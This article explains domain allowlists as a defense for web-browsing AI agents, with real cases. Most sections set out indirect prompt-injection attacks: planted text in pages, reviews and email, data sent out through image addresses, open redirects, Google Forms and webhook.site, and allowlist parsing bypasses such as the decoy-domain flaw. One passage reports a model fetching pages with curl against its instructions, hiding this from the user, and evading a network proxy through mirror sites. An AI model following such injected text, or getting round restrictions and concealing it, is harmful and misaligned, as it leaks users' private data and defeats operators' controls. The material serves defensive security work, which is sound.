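# Domain allowlists as a defense for web-browsing AI agents

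## What a domain allowlist is and what it can stop

A domain allowlist is a list of the only domains that an AI agent may visit or act on. Software around the agent checks each address before the agent opens it and blocks any whose domain is not on the list. The allowlists discussed here are for browser agents, which are language models that carry out a user's task by opening and reading pages, clicking, and typing in a web browser. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Claude for Chrome and Gemini in Chrome. An allowlist limits the damage such an agent can do when text on a web page takes control of it.

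### How a web page can take over a browser agent

A browser agent works in a loop. Software sends the model the user's request and either a screenshot of the current page or a text outline of its headings, fields and buttons. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button, typing text or opening an address. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, and the loop starts again. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes agents that complete sign-ups, checkouts and bookings this way.

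The developer's instructions, the user's commands and a stranger's web page reach the model as one run of text, with little to show which part has authority. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this "context flattening".

An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. On the web, the planted text may be on the attacker's own site or, as Parker (2025) points out in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, in a customer review or embedded frame on a reputable site. The text can be invisible to the user. Vardanyan describes how researchers at the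 browser company Brave hid instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the agent visited other sites and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

The harm depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the abilities an attacker can exploit. Many agents also work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to email, bank and work accounts.

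### The parts of a web address

An allowlist works on web addresses, which have several parts.

| Part | Example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol the browser uses |
| Host | `crm.example.com` | The name of the server |
| Port | `443` | A numbered channel on that server, usually left out |
| Path | `/customers/lee` | The page or file on the server |
| Query | `?sort=date` | Further data for the server |

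In this host name, `example.com` is the registered domain and `crm` marks a subdomain, which the domain's owner can create at will. The scheme, host and port together make up the origin, which browsers use to separate websites. Under the same-origin policy, a browser stops a page from reading content that belongs to another origin, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank's page in another.

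A browser agent can undo that protection because it may be able to read both pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. They stole data across origins through ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, and found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. In such browsers, the same-origin policy protects data only to the extent that the agent resists prompt injection.

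A server receives the full path and query of every request that reaches it, so either can carry data out. An attacker can inject text that instructs the agent to write a secret into the query of an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. The attacker's server has the secret as soon as the request arrives, even if it returns a blank page. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

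### Allowlists, blocklists, permissions and confirmations

A blocklist names the domains that an agent may not visit and permits all others. When an attacker registers a new domain, a blocklist lets the agent visit it until somebody discovers it and adds it to the list, while an allowlist excludes it from the start. David C warns of a similar weakness in filters that look for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

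A site permission is a user's or administrator's approval for an agent to use one website. An allowlist may simply be a collection of these approvals, but they can be given at different times. An administrator can set the list before the task starts. If the agent instead asks a user to approve a site during the task, injected text may have told it to open that site. Vardanyan adds that people who get many such requests start approving them by habit.

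A confirmation step requires the user to approve an action, whatever site it takes place on. Parker writes that Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user's confirmation before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. This can catch a harmful action on an approved site, which an allowlist cannot do. But it depends on the user's judgment, and Lan and colleagues doubt that users can tell whether a request presented as a "connectivity verification" is genuine.

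### The two jobs of an allowlist

An allowlist can interrupt an attack at two points. It can keep the agent from opening a hostile page, so the planted text never enters the context. If planted text gets in another way and hijacks the agent, the list can still stop the agent from reaching the attacker's server.

The security firm Trail of Bits broke into several unnamed agentic browsers and sorted the attacks by data flow in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Stealing data from a user's accounts required three flows: hostile text entering the context, private data entering the context from a logged-in site, and data leaving the context for the outside. An allowlist's two jobs are to restrict the hostile text coming in and the data going out. It doesn't restrict the private data coming in, because the agent often needs that data for its work.

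An agent may need one allowlist for reading and another for acting. A news site, for example, may be safe enough to read but not to type a customer's details into. Google's design for Chrome has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The browser does not show the model frames from any other origin. According to Parker, the first version tracks only the origins where the agent may both read and act.

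Vardanyan gives the example of an agent that extracts records from a customer database and updates Salesforce, an online service for managing sales and customers. He argues that the agent's software should restrict network access to those two domains. If the agent is looking for a missing phone number and tries to open a search result that leads to an attacker's page, the software blocks the request, so the model never reads the page.

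Now suppose the attacker fills in the company's public contact form, and the message lands in the customer database. The agent has to read that database, so the list doesn't stop it from reading the message. If the model follows an instruction in the message to send the customer records to an outside server, the list blocks the request. But if the instruction is to overwrite the phone numbers in Salesforce, the edit goes through because every address involved is on the list.

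Vardanyan writes that the restriction prevents exfiltration to third-party servers regardless of any injected instructions. This is true for direct requests to servers off the list, but the restriction does not prevent damage inside the two permitted services. To limit that damage, he recommends another rule, enforced in code, that blocks clicks on page elements with words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer" unless the user confirms. He bases his argument on a year of running a commercial browser agent and gives no figures for attacks with and without the list.

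### The argument for the defense

The argument has three premises:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.
2. Code outside the model can block a request whatever the model outputs.
3. The attacker needs a destination that the list excludes.

David C attributes the model's unreliability to the lack of separation between commands and data in language models. A programmer can send a database its commands and data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model instead predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. David C calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. This weakness has appeared in shipped products. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords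 with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six AI browser tools tested by the security firm LayerX leaked data when a page presented the request as part of a game.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that 3.70% of attack attempts achieved the attacker's goal without added safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.93%. With safeguards that scan incoming content and block dangerous actions, the rate for Opus 5 in the browser fell to zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

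An allowlist is still useful given these results, though it has much less to catch. The zero result is for the model and the protective software combined. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can plant text on many pages and revise it after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to banking and email.

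The premise about code is the strongest of the three. A model cannot open a connection itself. It outputs a request that other software carries out, so a check at that point works even when an injection has succeeded. This is why David C recommends putting design effort into such deterministic safeguards. The check must still parse each address correctly and cover every route to the network.

A written rule against visiting a site is weaker than code that blocks it, but an allowlist in the browser does nothing about a second tool with its own network access. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found a case where the approved tool could not reach a site, so the model used curl, a command-line download program, even though its instructions forbade fetching web pages that way. It did not tell the user. In several evaluations, the model also tried to get around a network proxy that blocked certain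 websites, for example by using mirror sites. Attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the cases it describes involved no attacker.

The weakest premise is that the attacker needs a destination off the list. Many useful sites display text from strangers, and some also let the agent send text back. Trail of Bits planted instructions in an Instagram direct message and got an agent to collect the user's contact names, which it could return through the same chat. An attacker may also want a false answer, a deleted record or an unwanted purchase, none of which requires a connection to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits used only a document it had put on the code-sharing site GitHub to make an agent report that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The premise holds for one important kind of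 attack, in which the agent sends stolen data directly to a server that the attacker controls.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how well an allowlist stops that kind of theft. They built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, and placed a secret in its context. The user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. The researchers counted a leak when a request arrived at that server, regardless of what the agent told the user. In their main experiment, 423 of 480 runs leaked, and the agent's written answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the server received nothing.

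They then compared defenses, testing each one in 30 runs. The hardened system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and to follow only the user. The delimiters were tags that marked the page's text as untrusted.

| Defense | Runs in which the model attempted the leak | Share of runs that leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| Delimiters | 100% | 1.000 |
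| System prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0.000 |

The difference between 0.667 and 0.567 is three runs out of 30, too few to show that delimiters help beyond the system prompt alone. The allowlist held four domains, and the software accepted only exact matches. The list did not prevent the hijacking, and the model attempted the leak in all 30 of those runs, but the software blocked it every time. The model had already read the hostile page in every run, so the experiment tested only whether a list can stop data from leaving, not whether it can keep hostile pages out. Blocked requests can also help detect attacks. David C advises logging failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries, and the failures can reveal them early.

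The allowlist's result of zero leaks mostly confirms that the code worked, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker domain that no reasonable list would include and tested the allowlist without redirects, the responses that send a browser from one address to another. A crude blocklist of suspicious domain endings and of words such as "collect" in the path also brought leaks to zero, so the test cannot show that an allowlist is better. However, an attacker could get past that blocklist by choosing a more ordinary address.

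It also covered only one small model. Lan and colleagues suspect that larger models could be more exposed because they follow instructions more faithfully, but Anthropic's later figures show that a capable model can be hard to hijack. A different model would probably change the results for the prompt-based defenses a good deal, but it should matter far less for the allowlist, which compares a domain with four entries. An attacker who can use an address on the list is a more serious threat to the allowlist's result. Lan and colleagues name three ways to get such an address: compromising a legitimate site, taking over a neglected subdomain, or finding a trusted site that will redirect visitors anywhere.

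## How a browser agent checks an address against the list

Before a browser agent opens an address, its software has to establish which server the browser would contact and whether that server's name is on the list. Suppose the list contains `crm.example.com` and the model asks for `https://CRM.Example.com:443/customers/lee`. The check takes five steps:

1. The software parses the address, which means splitting it into its parts.
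2. It takes the host, `CRM.Example.com`.
3. It normalizes the host by rewriting it in a standard form. Capitals make no difference in host names, so the result is `crm.example.com`.
4. It compares the result with each entry on the list.
5. If an entry matches, the browser opens the address. Otherwise the software blocks it and returns an error to the model.

The software should refuse an address if the parser fails or finds no host. A copy of the code on Glama shows that an older version of Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, did this, but it let the agent visit any site if the list was empty. In agent-browser, a browser-control tool from Vercel, an empty list produces an error instead, according to its *Security* documentation.

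Some lists also restrict the scheme. The domain name system (DNS) translates a host name into a server's numeric address, and attackers who can tamper with that translation can redirect connections for an approved name to their own server. *Connection Allowlists*, a draft browser specification by West, therefore advises developers to list only secure schemes such as `https`. The attacker's server would then also need a certificate for the approved name.

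### Matching the host name

An exact entry matches one host. A subdomain pattern such as `*.example.com` saves an administrator from listing every host a company uses, but it also admits subdomains that the company has neglected or given to customers.

The same entry can match different hosts in different tools. In agent-browser, `example.com` matches only that host, while `*.example.com` matches the bare domain and all its subdomains. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, treats a plain `example.com` as covering every subdomain. An administrator who copied a list from agent-browser to Browserbase would therefore allow many more hosts. In the sample code in AWS's *Nova Act SDK security*, written for Amazon's browser agent, `*.example.com` does not match `example.com` itself.

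Browser Use prohibits patterns such as `example.*` because anyone could register the name under another top-level domain. It also turns off pattern matching in lists of 100 or more domains to make lookups faster. A wildcard entry in such a list would no longer match subdomains, which would block legitimate pages but not let hostile ones in.

Comparing raw text is unsafe because an approved name can appear in an address without being its host. If the list contains `example.com`, each of these tests accepts an address it should refuse:

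| Flawed test | Address that passes | Actual host |
|---|---|---|
| The address contains `example.com` | `https://attacker.test/?x=example.com` | `attacker.test` |
| The address starts with `https://example.com` | `https://example.com.attacker.test/` | `example.com.attacker.test` |
| The host ends with `example.com` | `https://badexample.com/` | `badexample.com` |

The owner of `attacker.test` can create a subdomain that begins with an approved name, so a matching start doesn't show that a host is approved. A correct subdomain test accepts a host only if it equals `example.com` or ends with `.example.com`, including the leading dot.

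Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had this flaw before version 1.0.111. It checked whether an address started with a trusted domain, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* gives `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` as a host that would have passed. An attacker who registered such a name could have received automatic requests from the agent without the user's consent. The older Browser Use code on Glama had a similar weakness. If an entry included a scheme, the code accepted any address that began with that entry, so `https://example.com` would also have admitted the second address in the table.

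Normalization matters most for numeric addresses, which can be written in several ways. A browser treats `2130706433` as `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Browser Use has an option to block numeric addresses, but Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Path Traversal* reports that unusual spellings got past it until version 0.12.7. That option works like a blocklist, whereas an allowlist of domain names normally rejects an unusual spelling because it matches no entry.

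### The decoy domain in Browser Use

A more serious parsing error affected the Browser Use allowlist itself. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) examined the project's source code and found a way to bypass its domain check. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-47241.

It relies on a little-used feature of web addresses. An address can include a username and password before the host, separated from it by an `@` sign. GitHub's *Browser Use allows bypassing `allowed_domains` by putting a decoy domain* (2025) gives the example `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, with `example.com` as the only approved domain. The check went wrong as follows:

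1. Python's address parser returned everything between the two slashes and the path: `example.com:pass@localhost:8080`.
2. To remove the port number, the code cut this text at the first colon and kept the left-hand part, `example.com`.
3. That matched the list, so the code approved the address.
4. The browser correctly treated `example.com` as a username and `pass` as a password, and connected to port 8080 on `localhost`, the machine it was running on.

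With an ordinary address such as `https://example.com:443`, cutting at the first colon after `https://` gives the correct domain, so simple tests would not have revealed the error. An attacker could use the error to make the agent reach services on the local machine or internal network. An attacker could also put their own server after the `@` sign, which defeats both purposes of the allowlist.

Browser Use fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45 in May 2025. The later code on Glama uses the host that Python's parser provides as a separate value, which for this address is `localhost`. GitHub rated the flaw critical, assuming an attack would be easy and expose a lot of confidential data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rated it medium, assuming an attack would be difficult and expose no data. GitHub's rating seems more accurate, because the flaw let the agent connect directly to any server despite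 the allowlist.

A standard parser removes this error, but the check and the browser may still parse a malformed address differently. A check inside the browser avoids that problem because it works on the address the browser is about to request.

### An allowlist in the prompt

The easiest way to add an allowlist is to write the domains into the model's instructions and tell it to refuse all others. The model then has to apply the rule itself, so a prompt injection that changes the model's behavior can also make it ignore the rule.

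In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested such a rule on seven models. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket chatbot with a tool that fetches any address the model supplies. Although TicketOracle is not a browser agent, its model also decides which addresses to request. Its server ran an administrative service that the chatbot could reach but outsiders could not.

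In four direct attacks, the attacker typed requests into the chat telling the chatbot to probe a port, read user records, delete data, or make a change that returned no visible response. The researchers ran each attack ten times per model. Without the list, five of the seven models were vulnerable to at least one attack, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all four. None of the attacks worked on any model when the list was in the prompt.

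In the indirect attack, the attacker planted a notice in a concert review, falsely claiming that the list now included the administrative address. An ordinary user then asked about the concert, and the chatbot read the review.

| Model | Successful indirect attacks without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Each of the other five | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

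The researchers added the false notice only when testing the version with the list, so the increase for Llama doesn't show that the list made the model more vulnerable. The ten trials ran within one conversation, so they were not independent. Still, an older model ignored its written allowlist every time, and the attacker only had to claim falsely that the rule had changed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that a rule in the prompt is a useful guardrail but should not be the main security boundary. In the Silent Egress experiment, by contrast, the allowlist enforced in code blocked every attempt.

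A list in the prompt can still help alongside a check in code. Browser Use puts the approved domains in its system prompt, which lets the model plan with them in mind instead of wasting steps on blocked sites.

### Checks in the agent's tools

A check in the tool code runs when the model calls a function to open an address. In narrow applications, the tool doesn't have to accept addresses from the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event identifier, which the application validates and uses to build the address. A general browser agent can't work this way because it has to follow links that its developers didn't foresee.

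A tool check misses some routes to the network. A command to click a button contains no address to check. In the current version of Browser Use, the model also writes Python code to control the browser. The supplied functions for opening pages block addresses that are not on the list. In *browser-use 1.0.8*, Zunic (2026) describes this restriction as "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox" and warns that it does not cover most other network code the model might write.

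The model must also be unable to change the list. In agent-browser, a tool argument such as the name of a page element could include an `--allowed-domains` setting that overrode the operator's list. agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix on October 28, 2026. Aikido found that a retry tool in Browser Use could silently drop the list. In Chrome's agent, a separate component approves new origins, and Google keeps untrusted web content away from it so that a hostile page cannot influence its decisions.

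### Checks on navigation

The software can also check the address whenever a tab starts to load a new page. This covers link clicks and pages that scripts open, whether or not the model named an address.

The older Browser Use code checked each address before navigation, again after the page had loaded, and whenever a new tab appeared. The check after loading could catch a redirect to an unlisted site, but it could only close the tab. By then the site had received the request, including any private data in the address.

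In version 1.0.8, released on November 22, 2026, the browser itself blocks these navigations, including redirects and popups. It can't do so when the agent attaches to a Chrome window the user already has open, so the software instead resets the agent's tab to a blank page after such a navigation.

Amazon's Nova Act lets developers supply a function that checks the current address each time the agent observes the page. If the address is not on the list, the agent stops. This prevents further actions on the site, but the check runs after the request that opened the page, so it can't stop data from being sent in that request.

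### How an image can leak data

A navigation check covers only the main page's address. Once that page opens, the browser requests its subresources (images, scripts, frames and other data), often from other domains.

Suppose an agent is working in an approved company wiki and reads an injected instruction to add an image to a page. The image's address points to the attacker's server and includes a customer's phone number in the query. When the wiki displays the image, the browser requests that address, which sends the phone number to the attacker. The main page's address has not changed, so the navigation check does not block the request.

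Of the four tools in the table, only agent-browser blocks this kind of leak.

| Tool | Check on the main page | Check on requests the page makes |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use 1.0.8 | Before loading, in most modes | None |
| Browserbase | Before loading | None |
| Nova Act | After each observation | None |
| agent-browser | Before loading | Images, scripts, frames and data connections |

Browserbase calls its feature experimental and says it is meant to prevent unintended navigation, a more modest aim than stopping theft.

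agent-browser intercepts ordinary web requests before they leave the browser. WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, need separate treatment, so the tool replaces the browser functions that create them. Its documentation calls this "best-effort", because a page's scripts could restore the original functions if the operator lets the agent run its own JavaScript. The tool also disables WebRTC, a system for direct connections between browsers, because WebRTC traffic does not pass through the interception.

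This wider coverage has practical drawbacks. Many sites load scripts and fonts from other companies' domains, and their pages break unless the administrator adds those domains to the list. agent-browser also does not accept an allowlist with an existing Chrome profile or a browser that is already running, because pages there may have run before the check was in place. An agent with an allowlist therefore cannot work in the user's own logged-in browser.

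Even request interception can miss some requests. *Browser control risks*, which covers another agent, OpenClaw, says that these include redirects, a popup's first request and traffic from background scripts. It recommends a network restriction or a filtering proxy to block disallowed requests completely.

### A proxy or firewall outside the browser

A proxy is a server that relays traffic between the agent's machine and the internet. If all of the machine's internet traffic has to go through the proxy, the proxy can enforce the list on every program on that machine. This would cover the curl command that Claude Opus 5 used when its approved tool could not reach a site.

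GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a proxy that checks addresses for agents running in a container, an isolated environment for software. At the start of an `https` connection, the client sends the name of the host before encryption begins. The proxy compares this name with a blocklist and then an allowlist, and refuses any host on neither list. The container also loses its permission to change network rules, so malicious code inside it can't remove the restriction. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* uses the same method for Amazon's hosted agents but calls it only "the first layer" of defense.

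Because the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, it cannot read the path or query. It can block all of `attacker.test`, but it cannot permit one page on an approved host and refuse another, or distinguish reading a page from submitting a form. On a personal computer, a domain list in the firewall would also restrict the user's own browsing unless the agent ran on a separate machine or in a container.

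### Chrome's connection allowlists

On September 23, 2026, Chrome for Developers' *Connection allowlists* announced a further check inside the browser, introduced in Chrome 152. A website's server sends a `Connection-Allowlist` header with a page, listing the addresses that page may connect to, and Chrome blocks connections to any others. The website's owner sets this list, not the agent's user or operator.

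If the company wiki sent a header that permitted connections only to its own origin, Chrome would block the request for the attacker's image, even if the agent had added the image to the page. The rule also covers WebSockets, WebRTC and DNS prefetch, in which a browser looks up a host name before it needs the address. The header blocks redirects and WebRTC unless the site's owner permits them.

Websites could already use an older header, Content Security Policy, to restrict what their pages load. It sets separate rules for different types of request and doesn't cover some connections, including DNS prefetch and WebRTC. West argues that separate rules make little sense for preventing leaks, since a font request can carry data out as easily as an image request.

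An organization that runs its own internal sites can use the new header to block the image route on them. Elsewhere, an agent's operator depends on each site to send the header, and an attacker has no reason to do so. West also warns that the list applies to a single page or background script, so a malicious script may get around it through another page on the same origin with a looser list. To prevent this, Chrome for Developers advises site owners to put untrusted code in a frame that the browser treats as a separate origin.

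## How attacks pass through allowed sites and redirects

A browser agent's software can correctly check every address against the allowlist and still let an attack through, because the attacker may be able to use an allowed site.

### Hostile text on an allowed site

Attackers can easily plant instructions in comment sections. For *HackedGPT* (2025), researchers at the security firm Tenable set up blogs, left instructions in the comments and asked ChatGPT to summarize the pages. ChatGPT passed the browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's saved memories or conversation, so in theory a hijacked SearchGPT had nothing private to steal. SearchGPT followed the comment and ended its summary with new instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read those instructions as part of its own conversation and followed them. An attacker could post the same comment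 on a popular news site that many administrators would allow.

Review sites carry the same risk. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test in which a user had a review site open and asked the assistant Superhuman Go whether anything in their email would help address the negative reviews. Text planted on the site made the assistant put revenue and cost figures from an email into the address of a one-pixel image on the attacker's server. An allowlist of destinations could have blocked that image, but an allowlist of sites the assistant may read would probably have included the review site.

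Email is the hardest case, since anyone can send a message to an inbox that the agent has to read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a hostile email that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email claims that the assistant is authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, describes a more damaging attack from August's Black Hat security conference. A single request to summarize an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive, and give the attacker control of the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts.

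Advertisements can also bring hostile text onto a reputable page. Lan and colleagues name compromised advertising networks as one route, though they did not test it. They did test instructions placed in the page's description metadata, which browsers don't display, and 29 of 30 direct attacks that tried to send the secret in one request succeeded.

Removing every site that shows text from strangers would rule out email and much of the web, so it is more practical for an administrator to limit what the agent can reach while it reads such text. Borah recommends keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of the browser profile the agent uses. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes believe a lie, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give.

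The model's own resistance also helps, but it can depend on how its instructions are worded. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested confidentiality rules in a model's instructions. A rule that protected the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but with a rule that named specific behaviors without this phrase, the rate was 48.8%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, though that evaluation tested the coding agent Claude Code, not a browser agent.

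### Allowed services that record what they receive

A reputable domain can also give an attacker somewhere to collect stolen data. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on Antigravity, a Google code editor whose AI agent can hand tasks to a browser agent. The browser agent's default allowlist included `webhook.site`, a service that gives anyone a web address and shows them every request that reaches it.

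In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user asked for help with a software integration guide found online. The guide contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect code and credentials. A setting prevented the agent from opening the credentials file, so it printed the file's contents with a terminal command. It then wrote the credentials into the query of a `webhook.site` address, and the browser agent opened that address. The allowlist, as configured, permitted the request, and the attacker could read the credentials in the request log.

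Willison's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025) noted that Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix. Later accounts disagree about what the default allowlist contains. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide* reports that `webhook.site` was still on it in March 2026, while Bumbii Tech's *Browser Management* says that the initial list contains only `localhost`. Both may be right, since Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes a local text file that users can choose to fill with a default list. Users can check the file for `webhook.site` and delete it.

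Few administrators would approve a request-logging service on purpose, but many would approve Google Docs. Superhuman's email assistant could load images only from certain domains, including `docs.google.com`. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which accepts answers written into a web address. PromptArmor used this to steal email in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. The user did not have to open it.
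2. The user asked the assistant to summarize recent mail, so the assistant read the hostile message along with the others.
3. The assistant wrote the contents of other emails into a link to the attacker's form and presented the link as an image.
4. The user's browser requested the "image", and Google stored the emails as a form response that the attacker could read.

A single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday.

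The same mistake has occurred in several products. In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot could load images from any subdomain of `google.com`. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone could run a script on `script.google.com` to collect the data. PromptArmor reported the Google Forms route in OpenAI's Codex in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it, according to *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, the interface other programs use to access its services. Willison describes how injected text supplied the attacker's API key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

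PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests checking whether an outsider can monitor requests to an address on the domain, or have the agent submit data to the outsider's account. GitHub and the software registry npm fail this test because anyone can publish there. If the agent needs such a service, the provider can restrict the account as well as the domain. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recommends that Claude's code environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That restriction would have blocked the attacker's key in the Cowork attack.

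### Redirects

A redirect can take the browser from an allowed site to the attacker's server without further action by the agent. Suppose the allowlist contains `example.com`, and that site's `/go` page forwards visitors to whatever address appears in its query. Security researchers call this an open redirect. The attacker uses injected text to instruct the agent to open the page with an `attacker.test` address in the query, followed by a customer's phone number.

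1. The software checks the requested address, finds `example.com` on the list and approves it.
2. The server at `example.com` replies with a redirect to the address on `attacker.test`.
3. The browser requests that address, which gives the attacker the phone number.
4. The attacker's server replies with another redirect, to `example.com/help`.
5. The browser loads the help page, and the agent continues from there.

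The software has to check each new address before the browser requests it, which in this example means between steps 2 and 3. If it checks only the first address, it will miss the redirect, because the browser has not yet received the new address. A check on the final page happens after the browser has requested the redirect address, and here it would find nothing wrong because the browser has returned to `example.com`.

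Some tools don't check redirects against their allowlists. Playwright MCP, which lets language models control a browser, has a list of allowed origins, but Playwright's *Configuration* warns that the list is "not a security boundary" and does not affect redirects. Mantis, a smaller agent project, checks only the address in the agent's navigation step, and its browser then follows redirects to sites off the list. Chrome's connection allowlists do check a redirect's destination before the browser follows it, according to Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial*.

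Before displaying a link or image, ChatGPT used a check named `url_safe` to determine whether the address was safe. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports that this check always approved `bing.com`. Bing's search results use tracking links on that domain, which forward visitors to the sites in the results. An attacker could therefore get a page into Bing's index and use that page's tracking link to pass the check.

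The tracking links could not be changed, so an attacker could not add a phone number to one. Tenable instead indexed a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send a word, ChatGPT displayed the links for the word's letters in order as images, and the user's browser followed each link to Tenable's server. Tenable reported the redirect to OpenAI in December 2024, and its advisory listed no fix as of March 2025. In November 2025, Tenable said that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings but that several attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5.

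Sometimes the allowed site itself contacts the attacker. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a victim clicked a link that opened Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page with the attacker's instructions already in the search box. Copilot found an email and put its subject line into an image address. Microsoft's rules let the page load images from Bing, and Bing's image search accepts the address of an image to analyze. The victim's browser contacted only Bing, but Bing's server fetched the attacker's address, which contained the subject line in its path.

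No check in the browser or on the user's network can detect that last request, because it goes directly from Bing to the attacker. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned images in Copilot's answers into plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Varonis advises administrators to look for allowed domains that fetch addresses supplied by users.

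### Trusted subdomains

A wildcard entry extends trust to everyone who can run code on any matching subdomain. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* shows how this exposed Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. The extension's allowlist accepted messages from any subdomain of `claude.ai`. Unlike the other lists in this section, it controlled which websites could send instructions to the agent rather than where the agent could go.

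One of those subdomains, `a-cdn.claude.ai`, hosted CAPTCHA tests from another company, Arkose Labs. Koi found no flaw it could use in the current version, but an old version that was still online let an attacker run their own code. A malicious website could load the old test in an invisible frame and use it to send a message to the extension, which treated the message as a request from the user. The user only had to visit the malicious site for the attacker to gain control of the agent, which could then read the user's files or send email.

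Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a fix that accepts messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA flaw in February.

Wildcards are risky on lists of allowed destinations. An administrator might allow `*.amazonaws.com` so that an agent can reach one storage folder, but any Amazon cloud customer can create a matching address. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact host instead.

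An allowlist entry can become unsafe after an administrator adds it. Salesforce's AI agent could load images from any subdomain of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, but that domain's registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received data about sales contacts from the agent, as Willison recounts. Salesforce then corrected its list and added a control on the links its agent can produce.

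### OpenAI's exact-URL check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that lists of trusted sites are not enough, partly because of redirects and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. OpenAI's alternative lets an agent fetch a URL automatically only if that exact URL was already publicly known.

The check relies on an index of public web addresses that OpenAI's crawler builds much as a search engine would, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads a page or image, the software looks for the complete address in the index. If the address is there, the software loads it. Otherwise, it tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

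Suppose an attacker injects text telling the agent to open `https://attacker.test/log?phone=5550100`, where the number comes from the user's private records. The crawler is very unlikely to have seen that address, because the attacker could not have published it in advance without knowing the number. The redirect through `example.com` would fail for the same reason, since its first address also contains the number. The check would probably have caught the `webhook.site` and Google Forms addresses too, because the agents had just written private data into them.

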